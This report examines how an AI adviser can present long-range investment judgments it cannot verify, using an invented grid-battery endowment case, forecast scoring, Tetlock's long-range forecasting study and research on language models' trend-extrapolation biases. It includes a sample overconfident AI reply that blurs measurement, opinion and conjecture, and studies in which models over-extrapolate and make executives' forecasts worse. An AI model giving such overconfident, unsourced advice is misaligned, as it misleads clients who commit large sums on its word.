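# How an AI adviser should present long-range strategic judgments it cannot verify

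## Long-range advice and why it cannot be checked

Investors and companies now ask AI assistants questions whose answers nobody can check for years, such as whether to enter a market, build a plant or lock money into a fund. The answers contain strategic judgments, which are predictions or recommendations that a large, hard-to-reverse decision depends on. An assistant cannot verify these judgments when it makes them. It can tell the client what they are based on, but a fluent answer can easily leave that out.

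Take an invented case. An endowment, a pool of invested money whose returns pay for a university's work, asks an assistant whether to commit 15% of its portfolio for ten years to grid battery storage. These are large batteries that take in electricity when it is cheap and sell it back when it is dear. A typical reply might run:

> The cost of grid batteries has been falling quickly and will keep falling through the 2030s. Investors regard storage as essential to a grid that runs on wind and solar power. Those who move early will secure the best sites and earn strong returns over the decade. A 15% commitment is a reasonable way to take part in this growth.

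The first sentence starts as a measurement and becomes a forecast at "will go on". The second reports an opinion without a source or date. The third is conjecture. The recommendation depends mostly on that conjecture, but a trustee reading quickly would not know this, because all four sentences have the same assured tone.

Many investors read replies like this. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, cites four recent surveys in which 54 to 70% of investors had used AI for investment information or decisions. Amundi's *Decoding Investor Advice & Influences* (2026) reports that 70% of some 13,000 investors used AI tools at least occasionally when making investment decisions. Opinium's *AI and Investing*, a June 2026 survey of 836 UK investors, found 54%. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) puts the share for personal financial advice in general at around half.

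These figures vary a lot with the wording of the question. 19% of Amundi's respondents named AI as a source of information, advice or guidance, and YouGov's *DIY investors* found that 14% of Americans who invest without an adviser use AI to learn about products or strategies. In HSBC's *The Trust Threshold* (2026), a survey of about 10,000 affluent investors, 12% called AI the most influential factor in their last investment decision. But people do act on AI's answers. *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026) reports, from Baldinger's data on one American platform, that investors followed 36% of the answers that recommended buying, and did so within ten trading days.

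An endowment that asked its question this directly would probably be ahead of its peers. The investment consultant NEPC surveyed 45 clients, including endowments, for *The State of AI in Institutional Investing* (2026) and found that they used AI overwhelmingly for office work such as summarising and drafting. None of the more than 230 asset managers in the same research relied on AI for final investment decisions. Another survey, summarised in the law firm Cooley's *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions*, found heavier use. Of the institutional investors in that survey, 68% reported extensive or moderate use of AI in research and decision-making, but only 10% gave it a primary, directing role.

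### What a claim can rest on

The basis of a claim is what it rests on, and the endowment's reply mixes three of them: trend, consensus and speculation.

A trend extrapolation extends a measured past rate of change into the future. For the battery case, an honest sentence of this type might read: "Average lithium-ion battery pack prices fell 8% in 2025, to $108 per kilowatt-hour, and ten more years at that rate would bring them to about $47." The 8% and $108 figures come from the energy research firm BloombergNEF (2025), and the $47 figure is calculated by applying the same 8% fall ten more times.

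A consensus view is one held by an identified group of people, or reflected in a market, at a stated date. An example is "BloombergNEF's analysts, working from 2025 costs, expect the cost of battery storage to fall 25% by 2035." The figures come from PCIM's *Battery storage costs hit record lows*, an article from a trade fair's news service. One firm is a weak consensus, but the client knows which firm it is and can ask others.

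Speculation is reasoned conjecture that is not based on a measured trend or a survey. One example is the claim that as more battery owners charge at midday and sell power in the evening, they will narrow the gap between midday and evening prices, so their returns may shrink even as batteries get cheaper.

How strongly a claim deserves belief is a separate matter from where it comes from, so these should not be read as a ranking with trends at the top and speculation at the bottom. BloombergNEF also tracks the lifetime cost of each megawatt-hour from a four-hour battery project. PCIM reports that this benchmark fell 27% in 2025, to $78, the lowest since the series began in 2009. That measurement is solid, but extending the same 27% fall each year for ten years gives a cost of about $3 in 2035, while BloombergNEF's own forecast implies about $59. Nobody should commit money based on the $3 figure.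 Trends can also reverse. BloombergNEF's benchmarks for solar, onshore wind and offshore wind all rose in 2025, after falling in previous years.

The conjecture that returns will shrink rests on a fairly ordinary mechanism. Chinese factories can already make roughly twice as many stationary storage cells a year as the whole world demands, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). Cheap equipment lets more competitors in, and their batteries compete for the same evening hours. An investment committee could reasonably give the conjecture more weight than the straight-line extrapolation. So the client needs to know both what each claim is based on and how much confidence it merits.

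### How anyone would mark a forecast

The horizon of a judgment is the time between making it and learning its outcome. Ground truth is the known outcome that someone could check the judgment against.

A forecast is easy to score once the outcome is known. Suppose an assistant gives an 80% probability that BloombergNEF's benchmark will come in below $70 next year. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The assistant scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the benchmark comes in below $70 and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. An assistant that had said 50% would score 0.25 either way.

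The score rewards honesty, and a line of algebra shows why. If the true chance of the event is *p* and the assistant states *q*, the expected score is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term is the luck in the event itself, which no forecaster can remove. The first disappears only when the stated probability equals the true one. If the true chance is 80%, stating 80% scores 0.16 on average, exaggerating to 95% scores 0.1825, and hedging to 50% scores 0.25. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training AI forecasters, scores its agents with one, and its prompt includes the warning "Both overconfidence and reflexive hedging cost you."

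Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If an assistant is well calibrated, about eighty of every hundred claims it puts at 80% should come true. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Someone who always says 50% about events that happen half the time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Calibration is also a property of a whole record, so a single claim at 80% cannot be well or badly calibrated. This is a problem for the endowment.

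### Why the outcome is missing

The most obvious obstacle is delay. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of AI forecasting, includes questions with horizons from seven days to ten years. It can score a forecast against the actual outcome only when the question's date arrives, which for a ten-year question from 2024 is 2034. For prediction-market questions that are still open, it compares the forecast with the previous day's crowd forecast, on the grounds that crowds tend to become more accurate as the resolution date approaches. A decade ahead, the crowd is largely guessing too, so this substitute is weakest for the long-range questions where the endowment would want it.

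Delay also removes the feedback that forecasters learn from. The model that wrote the reply will almost certainly be out of service by the time the endowment's ten years are up. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, asked forecasters to rate open research questions, including how effective long-term forecasting can be. Seven of nine scored that question's importance at 4 or higher, but it was also rated the least feasible of all the questions.

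Many judgments could not be scored even if everyone waited, because nobody made clear exactly what they meant. A checkable question in Forecast-Dojo includes the exact event, the measurement source and the resolution date. The battery reply has none of these. Its claim that costs "will go on falling" doesn't specify which costs. In 2025 pack prices fell 8% and the project benchmark fell 27%, according to the same research firm. Complete storage systems averaged $73 per kilowatt-hour in China and $219 in the United States, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply*. "Strong returns" is even vaguer, since almost any positive number would fit. Forecasting AI Progress notes that most existing long-term forecasts lacked a precise statement.

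The endowment also decides only once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same difficulty for predictions of when AI will reach human-level general intelligence. Because the event happens only once and has not yet occurred, there are no resolved forecasts to judge anyone by. Even after the event, one outcome is weak evidence of whose judgment is better. Suppose a client trusts two advisers equally, and one puts the chance of success at 80% while the other puts it at 60%. If the investment succeeds, the odds move only to four to three in favour of the first adviser.

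Pooling results across an assistant's many clients provides less evidence about its advice than the number of clients suggests. If a thousand endowments take the same storage advice in the same year, their results all depend on the same market, so the evidence is much closer to one observation than to a thousand. Assistants may be prone to giving many clients the same advice. In the data Gupta describes, a single Vanguard index fund received 54% of the AI recommendations.

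The endowment will also never see what would have happened without the commitment. Anyone can look up what a stock index returned over the same decade, but no one can look up which other funds the endowment would have picked, or which emergency it would have met with the cash it had tied up. In Morgan Stanley's *2026 Endowments Foundations Survey* (2026), 47% of respondents named liquidity, or access to ready cash, as the single greatest challenge of using alternative investments such as private equity and infrastructure, up from 21% in 2023. A company that enters one market instead of another may not even have an index to consult.

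A good result can also follow a bad judgment. If a gas shortage in 2031 pushed up evening electricity prices and the storage fund doubled in value, the line about early investors would look like foresight, even though nothing in the reply's reasoning concerned gas. Likewise, sound judgments made with 80% confidence turn out wrong one time in five.

Satisfaction surveys cannot separate luck from judgment. Amundi found that 63% of AI users had acted on a specific recommendation and that 88% of those were satisfied with the decision. It cautioned, however, that confidence can rise even when nobody properly tested the original choice. The same caution applies to Cooley's summary, in which 67% of institutional investors said AI had improved their firm's performance over the past year.

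### Not yet and never

Waiting helps only when a claim can't be checked because its outcome is still in the future. Precise wording makes a vague claim checkable, provided someone supplies it before the outcome is known; afterwards, each side will pick the reading that suits it. Neither will show how the endowment would have fared over the decade had it chosen differently. "Nobody can check this" can therefore mean that a claim needs time or clearer wording, or that checking it would require knowing what would have happened under a different choice. A single answer can contain both kinds of claim, along with some that can be checked immediately.

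| Claim in the battery case | Earliest possible check |
|---|---|
| The project benchmark fell 27% in 2025 | Today |
| BloombergNEF forecasts a 25% fall by 2035 | Today, as a report of what the firm believes |
| The benchmark will be below $60 in 2035 | When the 2035 figures come out |
| New batteries will squeeze owners' returns | Only after someone names a market, a measure and a date |
| Committing 15% was better than not committing | Never in full |

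Clients have some interest in this sorting. When Opinium asked UK investors what would increase their trust in AI-generated insights, the most common answer was evidence that the information is accurate (28%), followed by the ability to verify it independently (25%) and openness about data sources (23%). An assistant cannot prove that a ten-year judgment is accurate. For the top rows of the table, it can already disclose its sources and give clients a way to verify the claims independently, and it can admit that the bottom row will remain unresolved.

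The endowment could shorten some of the wait by asking for a probability on next year's benchmark and another for the year after, then scoring each forecast. But good calibration may not carry over to longer-range questions. Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis warns that forecasters can do well on short, well-specified questions and badly on long, fuzzy ones. A good score on next year's battery costs is decent evidence about the forecast for the following year, weak evidence about the forecast for the tenth year, and almost no evidence about whether 15% was the right amount to commit.

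## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

The psychologist Philip Tetlock is one of very few people who have collected probability forecasts for events ten or more years away and then waited to score them. In 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to a larger study of expert political judgment, he asked forecasters what would happen over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the scores in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

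### Nuclear weapons and borders

Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 possible nuclear powers, including Pakistan, Iran and Sweden, would declare itself a nuclear state and prove it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of 40 possible secessions and border changes. The researchers chose things that change slowly but do sometimes change, because they wanted questions of middling difficulty. It would have been too hard to name the American president 25 years ahead and too easy to predict that Iceland would not build a bomb.

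The table gives average Brier scores, next to what someone would have scored by answering "0%, no change" every time.

| Question and horizon | Always "no change" | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
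| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Most of the countries never changed, so the error score of 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50% is too easy to beat. Always forecasting "no change" is a fairer benchmark, and at 25 years the nuclear experts' error was less than half as large. Across all three horizons, the experts' error averaged 0.034, compared with 0.057 for non-experts. The experts were also better at distinguishing the countries that would go nuclear from the rest. For countries that did so within 25 years, experts had given an average probability of 72% and non-experts 52%. When experts gave a country a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

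Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. They averaged 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a difference well within chance. Both groups beat "no change", but at 25 years they only just beat a tougher baseline. Someone who knew that 23% of the borders would change, and who gave every one of them that same probability, would have scored 0.17 against their 0.15. (Nobody in 1997 could have known that figure, so the comparison is a harsh one.)

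Brier error also rose faster with each extra year on the border questions (about 0.005) than on the nuclear questions (about 0.002). That is roughly 2.5 times as fast, but because these figures are rounded, the true ratio could be anything from just under two to almost four. Horizon and expertise together explained only 5% of the variation in scores, so the particular country mattered far more than either.

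An adviser therefore can't discount all ten-year forecasts by the same amount. Tetlock and colleagues think the nuclear questions were easier because scientists understand the engineering behind a bomb much better than anyone understands why borders move. If the same reasoning holds for the endowment, battery costs, which have their own forecasting record, should be easier to predict than the evening power prices that a storage owner depends on. This is an analogy from two topics in world politics, so I would not put a number on it.

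### How much weight the study can bear

Tetlock and colleagues criticize their own work for its small samples, poor measures of expertise, flawed probability scale and rushed schedule. In 1988, participants counted as experts if they agreed that a good portion of their career had involved nuclear weapons or proliferation, and four of the thirteen did. The 1997 sample had eleven nuclear experts and nine border experts. The probability scale moved in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who thought the chance was 3% had to write 0, and 65% of all answers were zeros. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The researchers also concede that they asked easy questions about a calm period of history, which they call "loading the methodological dice".

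The small number of events is an even bigger limitation. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status on the nuclear list, and Pakistan tested in 1998 just after India did, so those two changes were hardly independent. The statistical test behind the experts' advantage uses 126 question scores, but six of those scores are for Pakistan alone, one for each horizon in each survey year. The advantage is probably real, but it rests on much less evidence than 126 scores would suggest.

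A single event could also have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and non-experts gave 13%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the researchers calculate, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score on these questions of 0.85 against the non-experts' 0.73. Any adviser who gives low probabilities to rare disasters will look good until one happens. A good record over a decade without a disaster is therefore poor evidence that an assistant has judged the worst case for a storage fund correctly.

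### Is long-range forecasting futile?

Tetlock and colleagues relate their results to an older debate between what they call Radical Skeptics and Moderate Meliorists. The skeptics hold that tiny differences in starting conditions change the course of history, that nobody can measure those differences, and that a forecaster who seems to see 25 years ahead has been lucky. The meliorists think many systems are more stable than that. They argue that forces such as treaties and deterrence can keep some things predictable for decades, although outside shocks will still surprise good forecasters. Tetlock once sounded closer to the skeptics, writing that there was no evidence forecasters could predict "anything ten years out beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

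Skeptics and meliorists can each explain away almost any result. A skeptic can call the nuclear experts' success a fluke, and a meliorist can blame the border experts' failure on hurried working conditions, though this second excuse is weak because the non-experts worked under the same conditions. Tetlock and colleagues would like each camp to say in advance how large an advantage it expects experts to have. The advantage is measured as an effect size, which is the gap between the two groups' scores divided by how much that gap varies from question to question.

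The researchers imagine a skeptic who expects an effect of zero beyond five years, give or take 0.1, and a meliorist who expects 0.2, give or take 0.15. The nuclear experts' effect size was 0.4. If both predictions follow bell curves, that result is about 800 times likelier under the meliorist's prediction than under the skeptic's. The ratio is unreliable, because the researchers invented both predictions after seeing the result and had picked the questions to give forecasters a chance. The effect for border changes was close to zero, which would have favoured the skeptic.

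The study weakens the strongest skeptical claim, that expertise is worthless for forecasting any subject more than five years ahead. But it doesn't show how common the predictable subjects are, and the endowment has no list of them to check for storage returns.

### Why older forecasts teach so little

In a review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, written before the 25-year scores came out, Luke Muehlhauser tried to score older forecasts made ten or more years ahead. There are plenty of these forecasts, but his main finding was that they are very hard to learn from.

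Many long-range forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Others are precise but hard to check because records are missing. Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000, but the people who later tried to check this found two sources, neither with a figure for 2000.

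Even forecasts that can be marked right or wrong usually lack a probability. Muehlhauser gives the example of a forecaster who is right half the time. That is a fair result if the claims were made with 50% confidence and a terrible one if they were made with 90%, so the record can't be judged unless the forecaster stated a confidence level. Most forecasting exercises also lack a baseline, so a reader can't tell whether the questions were hard or as easy as predicting that the world's population will exceed five billion.

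He also found few signs that the forecasters had much reason to care about accuracy. As far as he could tell, the forecasters behind the best-known long-range studies never went back to check them. He commissioned researchers whose methods he considered unusually transparent to do a new study of old forecasts, but its results were also hard to learn from.

The battery reply from the first section would belong with these forecasts. It is vague, gives no probability, and offers no simple alternative, such as holding a stock index, to compare the returns with. An assistant can fix all three problems when it answers, with little effort.

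### How many forecasts make a record

Good wording still leaves the problem of numbers. Suppose an assistant gives 70% to a series of claims, and a client suspects that such claims really come true only 60% of the time. If the assistant is right, the share that comes true among *n* independent forecasts will scatter around 70%, with a standard error (the typical size of the scatter) of √(0.7 × 0.3 / *n*). A common rule of thumb takes a gap seriously once it reaches two standard errors. For a gap of ten percentage points the client therefore needs

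2 × √(0.21 / *n*) = 0.10,

which gives *n* = 84.

The 84-forecast figure is lenient. If an assistant's claims come true 60% of the time, its result over 84 forecasts would, on average, fall on the two-standard-error line, so the client would catch the problem only about half the time. Catching it 80% of the time takes nearly 180 forecasts.

Samples this large are hard to collect at long horizons. An assistant that made ten such forecasts a year, each about an event ten years away, would make the 84th in its ninth year and learn the outcome in its nineteenth. All 84 would have to be 70% forecasts, because a record on 90% forecasts wouldn't show whether the 70% forecasts were well calibrated.

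The forecasts must also be independent, and 84 forecasts about storage would all depend on the same market. The assistant could spread its forecasts over unrelated subjects, but then the record would be weaker evidence of its accuracy on storage. Even a very large record has this weakness. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities matched the outcomes well overall but were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas.

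### Where AI forecasters stand

On questions that resolve within months, AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In FutureEval, a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. In the individual rankings for summer 2026, people still held the top four places, but bots took four of the top ten, up from one the season before.

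Other contests have had similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so its comparison depends on an extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) dropped his earlier view that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. He works with an AI forecasting company, but his evidence is public. On 20 August, a bot led the Summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

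The main dissent comes from the forecasting firm Good Judgment. Its paper *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark includes questions anyone with climate data can work on, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, while decision-makers bring the firm new political situations and problems with little data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial reason to say this, but the objection fits the endowment's case rather well because no database records what grid batteries earn once they are widespread.

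AI forecasters have done well in at least one contest that asked for predictions about a year ahead. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs an annual prediction contest with questions such as whether American deportations would double from one fiscal year to the next, an example one entrant discusses on the blog Entropic Thoughts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*, the best bot in the 2025 contest came 9th out of 2,975 participants and another came 11th. Beating more than 99% of a mostly human field is impressive, and the leading models have improved a great deal since. But this is a single contest covering one year's events.

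### From a few months to ten years

Nearly all the other AI results come from much shorter horizons. Metaculus scored its spring 2026 bots on 297 questions about events between January and May. A new system can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts.

Knowing the latest news helps a forecaster a lot over such a short period. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review of the field, cites a live test in which one leading system's Brier score became 3.6 times worse without web search. The news is much less useful for forecasting power prices in 2036, which depend on plants that nobody has planned yet and rules that nobody has written.

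Short contests also can't show how fast accuracy will fade. In Tetlock's study, Brier scores worsened by 0.002 a year for nuclear questions and 0.005 a year for questions about borders. At those rates, the scores would worsen by about 0.0007 and 0.0017 over four months, a difference that no contest of a few hundred questions could detect. Over ten years they would worsen by 0.02 and 0.05, so subjects that look equally predictable in a short contest can be very different over a decade.

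Comparing long and short questions on existing platforms is not a reliable way to measure long-range accuracy. The pseudonymous analyst niplav found that predictions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and PredictionBook were generally less accurate when people made them long before the answer arrived. Yet questions that took longer to resolve scored no worse than those that resolved quickly, and if anything slightly better. The likely reason is that people ask different kinds of questions about the distant future. They may ask mostly those whose answers seem fairly clear, which would make long-range forecasting look more accurate than it is.

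Short records may still deserve some weight. In Tetlock's data, the experts scored better than the comparison group on nuclear weapons at both five and 25 years. If that pattern is general, a forecasting contest can help a client choose between two assistants even when it can't show how accurate either will be. But the shortest horizon in that study was five years, far longer than any on which AI systems have a record.

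Direct evidence of long-range accuracy will come slowly. The earliest three-year questions on *ForecastBench*, asked in 2024, resolve in 2027. Hindcasts, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened, could supply long-range scores sooner, provided the answers weren't in the model's training data. For now, an assistant that mentions its forecasting record to the endowment should give the horizon with the score: "AI systems match top forecasters on questions a few months out, but nobody has tested them at ten years."

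## Extending a trend

Technology costs are at least one thing the endowment cares about for which researchers have tested long-range forecasts. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how far off a simple extrapolation of cost is likely to be, then checked their answer against the past costs of 53 technologies. An assistant can use their method to replace "costs will keep falling" with a figure and a range.

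Energy technologies show why a range is needed. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after adjusting for inflation. Nuclear electricity started at about the same time and became two or three times more expensive. The price of coal has moved up and down for 150 years with no long-term trend. A client who is told that battery costs will follow the solar pattern can fairly ask what evidence supports that forecast.

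### From a slope to a range

The method works with the logarithm of cost, because a cost that falls by the same percentage every year makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If *y* is the log of the cost in a given year, then

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ.

The drift, *μ*, is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The last term is that year's random shock, drawn from a bell curve whose standard deviation, *K*, measures how noisy the series is. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift.

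In a random walk, the effects of shocks persist. If a lithium shortage pushes battery costs 10% above their expected path this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher cost. Someone who fitted a line to past costs would instead treat the shortage as temporary and expect costs to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that random walk forecasts were more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

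To forecast *τ* years ahead, the method adds *τ* times the estimated drift to today's log cost. The estimated drift is the average of the last *m* yearly changes in log cost. The costs in the middle of the window cancel out, so the slope depends only on the first and last costs. An adviser who starts the window in an unusually expensive year will forecast a steeper fall, which is a good reason to tell the client where the window starts.

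The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, and because they accumulate, they contribute *K*²*τ* to the variance of the error. The estimated drift will also be somewhat off. An average of *m* noisy changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and the forecast repeats the same mistake every year for *τ* years, which contributes *K*²*τ*²/*m*. The total variance is *K*²*A*, where

*A* = *τ* + *τ*²/*m*.

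Over short horizons, nearly all of the error comes from new shocks. The error from misjudging the drift becomes equally large when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover, and larger beyond that.

The forecaster also has to estimate the noise from the same few changes. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond divide the forecast error by the estimated *K* times √*A*. The result follows a Student's t distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve with tails that get fatter as the data get fewer. A 95% range therefore extends 2.26 × *K* × √*A* on each side of the central forecast when there are ten yearly changes, and 2.78 × *K* × √*A* when there are five. A single change isn't enough to estimate the noise, so no range can be calculated. This applies to the $47 and $3 extrapolations for 2035 earlier in this report, which both extended a single year's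 fall.

### The battery case

Suppose the endowment's assistant has ten yearly changes in the cost of a storage project, with a drift of −0.10 and noise of 0.15. These figures are invented for batteries but match Farmer and Lafond's estimates for solar modules. A drift of −0.10 on the log scale is a fall of about 9.5% a year. With this much noise, the cost would still rise in about one year in four.

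One year ahead, *A* is 1 + 1/10 = 1.1, and the range extends 2.26 × 0.15 × √1.1 = 0.36 on either side of −0.10. Converting back from logs gives a central forecast of 0.90 times today's cost, and next year's cost should be between about 0.63 and 1.29 times today's.

Ten years ahead, *A* is 10 + 100/10 = 20. The central forecast is 0.37 times today's cost, a fall of nearly two-thirds, but the range runs from a fall of about 92% to a rise of about 68%. An assistant that gave only the central figure would not tell the trustees that there is about a one-in-twelve chance that batteries will cost more in ten years than they do today.

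More history would narrow the range, but only up to a point. With thirty yearly changes and the same drift and noise, the ten-year range would be 0.12 to 1.13. With only five changes, it would be 0.04 to 3.6, which is too wide to plan around.

### How the method did on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the method with hindcasts. They picked a year in the past, estimated the drift and noise from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast the cost for each later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave them 6,391 forecasts, covering products from transistors and solar modules to beer and polystyrene.

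The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula for *A* predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks in neighbouring years tend to push in the same direction, while the formula treats them as independent. Farmer and Lafond added a term for this and chose its strength so that the predicted errors matched the observed ones. In the battery case, the correction makes almost no difference after one year but a large difference after ten.

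| Years ahead | Central forecast (today's cost = 1) | 95% range, simple formula | 95% range, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.63 to 1.29 | 0.63 to 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.24 to 1.54 | 0.18 to 2.03 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.08 to 1.68 | 0.05 to 2.76 |

The corrected column is approximate because the correction works best with more than ten years of data. If the corrected figures are about right, the simple ten-year range, labelled 95%, would contain the true cost around 88% of the time.

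Forecasts generally improved as the researchers lengthened the window of past data from four years to sixteen. Technologies that improved faster also had noisier costs, so their forecasts tend to have wider ranges. At horizons beyond eleven years, costs fell somewhat more slowly than forecast, although few technologies had records long enough to test this.

The choice of technologies probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs showed no reliable improvement, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. They judged this from each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. The hindcasts therefore show how well extrapolation works for technologies that got cheaper. An endowment looking at a young technology can't be sure that it will be one of them.

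Even so, the method is more useful than giving no forecast. Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of data and the corrected formula to estimate a chance of about 5% that solar modules would be more expensive in 2030 than in 2013. A trustee can plan around this estimate, and anyone can check it against actual prices in 2030.

### Cheaper batteries and the investor's profit

The battery reply treats strong returns as a consequence of falling costs, but Farmer and Lafond forecast only unit cost. They decline to forecast even the full cost of solar electricity because it also depends on interest rates, installation and other equipment, for which they lacked consistent data. Profit also depends on what the battery's owner can charge.

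Falling costs can hurt someone who has already bought. Suppose a battery that costs $100 today must earn $15 a year to be worth building. If an identical one costs $37 in ten years, a newcomer will need to earn only about $5.50 a year. If competition pushes earnings down to that level, the early buyer will earn about $5.50 a year on equipment that cost $100. A steady fall in costs is also a reason to wait, because on the central forecast the equipment gets 9.5% cheaper with each year's delay.

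Profits could still rise. Demand for storage might outgrow supply for years, or the fund might sign long contracts that fix its income. It might also spread its purchases over the decade and benefit from the lower prices. Each possibility needs its own evidence, such as contract terms or a forecast of evening power prices. That evidence can't come from the cost series, so an assistant should not apply the "trend" label to its claims about returns.

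### How language models extend trends

All of this assumes that the assistant does the calculation. It could instead look at a column of figures and write down whatever seems likely to come next. Several studies have examined what language models do in that case.

Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank them for the following week. The stocks came from 1,283 contests on a website where people had done the same task. Weekly stock returns tend to reverse slightly, but GPT-4o favored the latest week's winners, and the stocks it ranked higher tended to do worse. Its rankings gave the latest week more than ten times as much weight as the week before, compared with about three times for the human players.

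The model was also too optimistic. Given up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns, it forecast an average return of 2.2% for the next month, while the stocks returned 1.1%.

A later version of the paper, by Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), includes a more revealing test, which used simulated market returns with different amounts of carry-over from one month to the next. In some series good months tended to follow good months, in some the months were unrelated, and in others bad months tended to follow good ones. The weight GPT-4o gave to the latest month hardly changed, from 6.6 with strong carry-over to 6.4 with none and 5.9 with strong reversals. GPT-4o was extending trends whether or not the data contained one. So when an assistant says it sees a trend, the client still needs to know what measurement supports it.

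Telling the models in general terms to avoid human biases had little effect. The best prompt, which summarised research on how investors over-extrapolate, reduced the weight on recent returns by only about 30%. The biases don't seem to come from a lack of knowledge. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green, notes that the models showed them despite demonstrably knowing the concepts from behavioural finance.

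Simple arithmetic also produced better ranges than the model did. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for ranges that should contain next month's return 80% of the time, and they contained it 69% of the time. Ranges taken directly from each stock's own history contained it 78% of the time. GPT-4o's forecasts of the average monthly return over the next ten years averaged 4.11%. Compounded, that is about 62% a year, compared with about 18% for the historical average in the data.

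Other experiments found that the forecast horizon matters. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, showed models charts of random series and asked them to forecast the next values. They set the persistence of each series, the share of a departure from the average that carries over to the next period. From the forecasts, they could work out how persistent each model took the series to be.

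The large models' one-step forecasts (from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) implied about the right persistence, while those of smaller models implied too much. The large models' five-step forecasts also implied too much, especially when the true persistence was low. This error grows quickly relative to the correct forecast as the horizon lengthens. If a series is 100 points above its average and the true persistence is 0.5, only about 3 points should remain after five periods. A forecaster who takes the persistence to be 0.8 will expect 33.

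When Bini and colleagues gave the large models the exact equation behind the series, the models' one-step forecasts became more biased.

These results hardly cover GPT-4o's successors, so they disagree about those models less than they might seem to. Chen and colleagues found similar habits in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but current models are far more capable than any of these and may extrapolate more sensibly. A current assistant is easy to test by giving it several simulated series with known drift, including some with zero drift, and checking whether its ten-year forecasts differ as they should. For advice to a client, it is safer to have the assistant run the calculation in code and report the result.

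### Executives and the price of Nvidia

Those studies tested models alone. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, studied people who consulted one. They showed about 300 managers and executives a chart of recent share prices for the chip-maker Nvidia, which had risen steeply, and asked each for a private forecast of the price one month later. Half then discussed the stock with colleagues, while the other half consulted ChatGPT. Everyone could then revise their forecast.

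The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and more confident, and its revised forecasts were less accurate than its original ones. Talking to colleagues made people more cautious, and their forecasts improved. The possible causes the researchers list include ChatGPT's reliance on past trends and people's tendency to defer to an authority.

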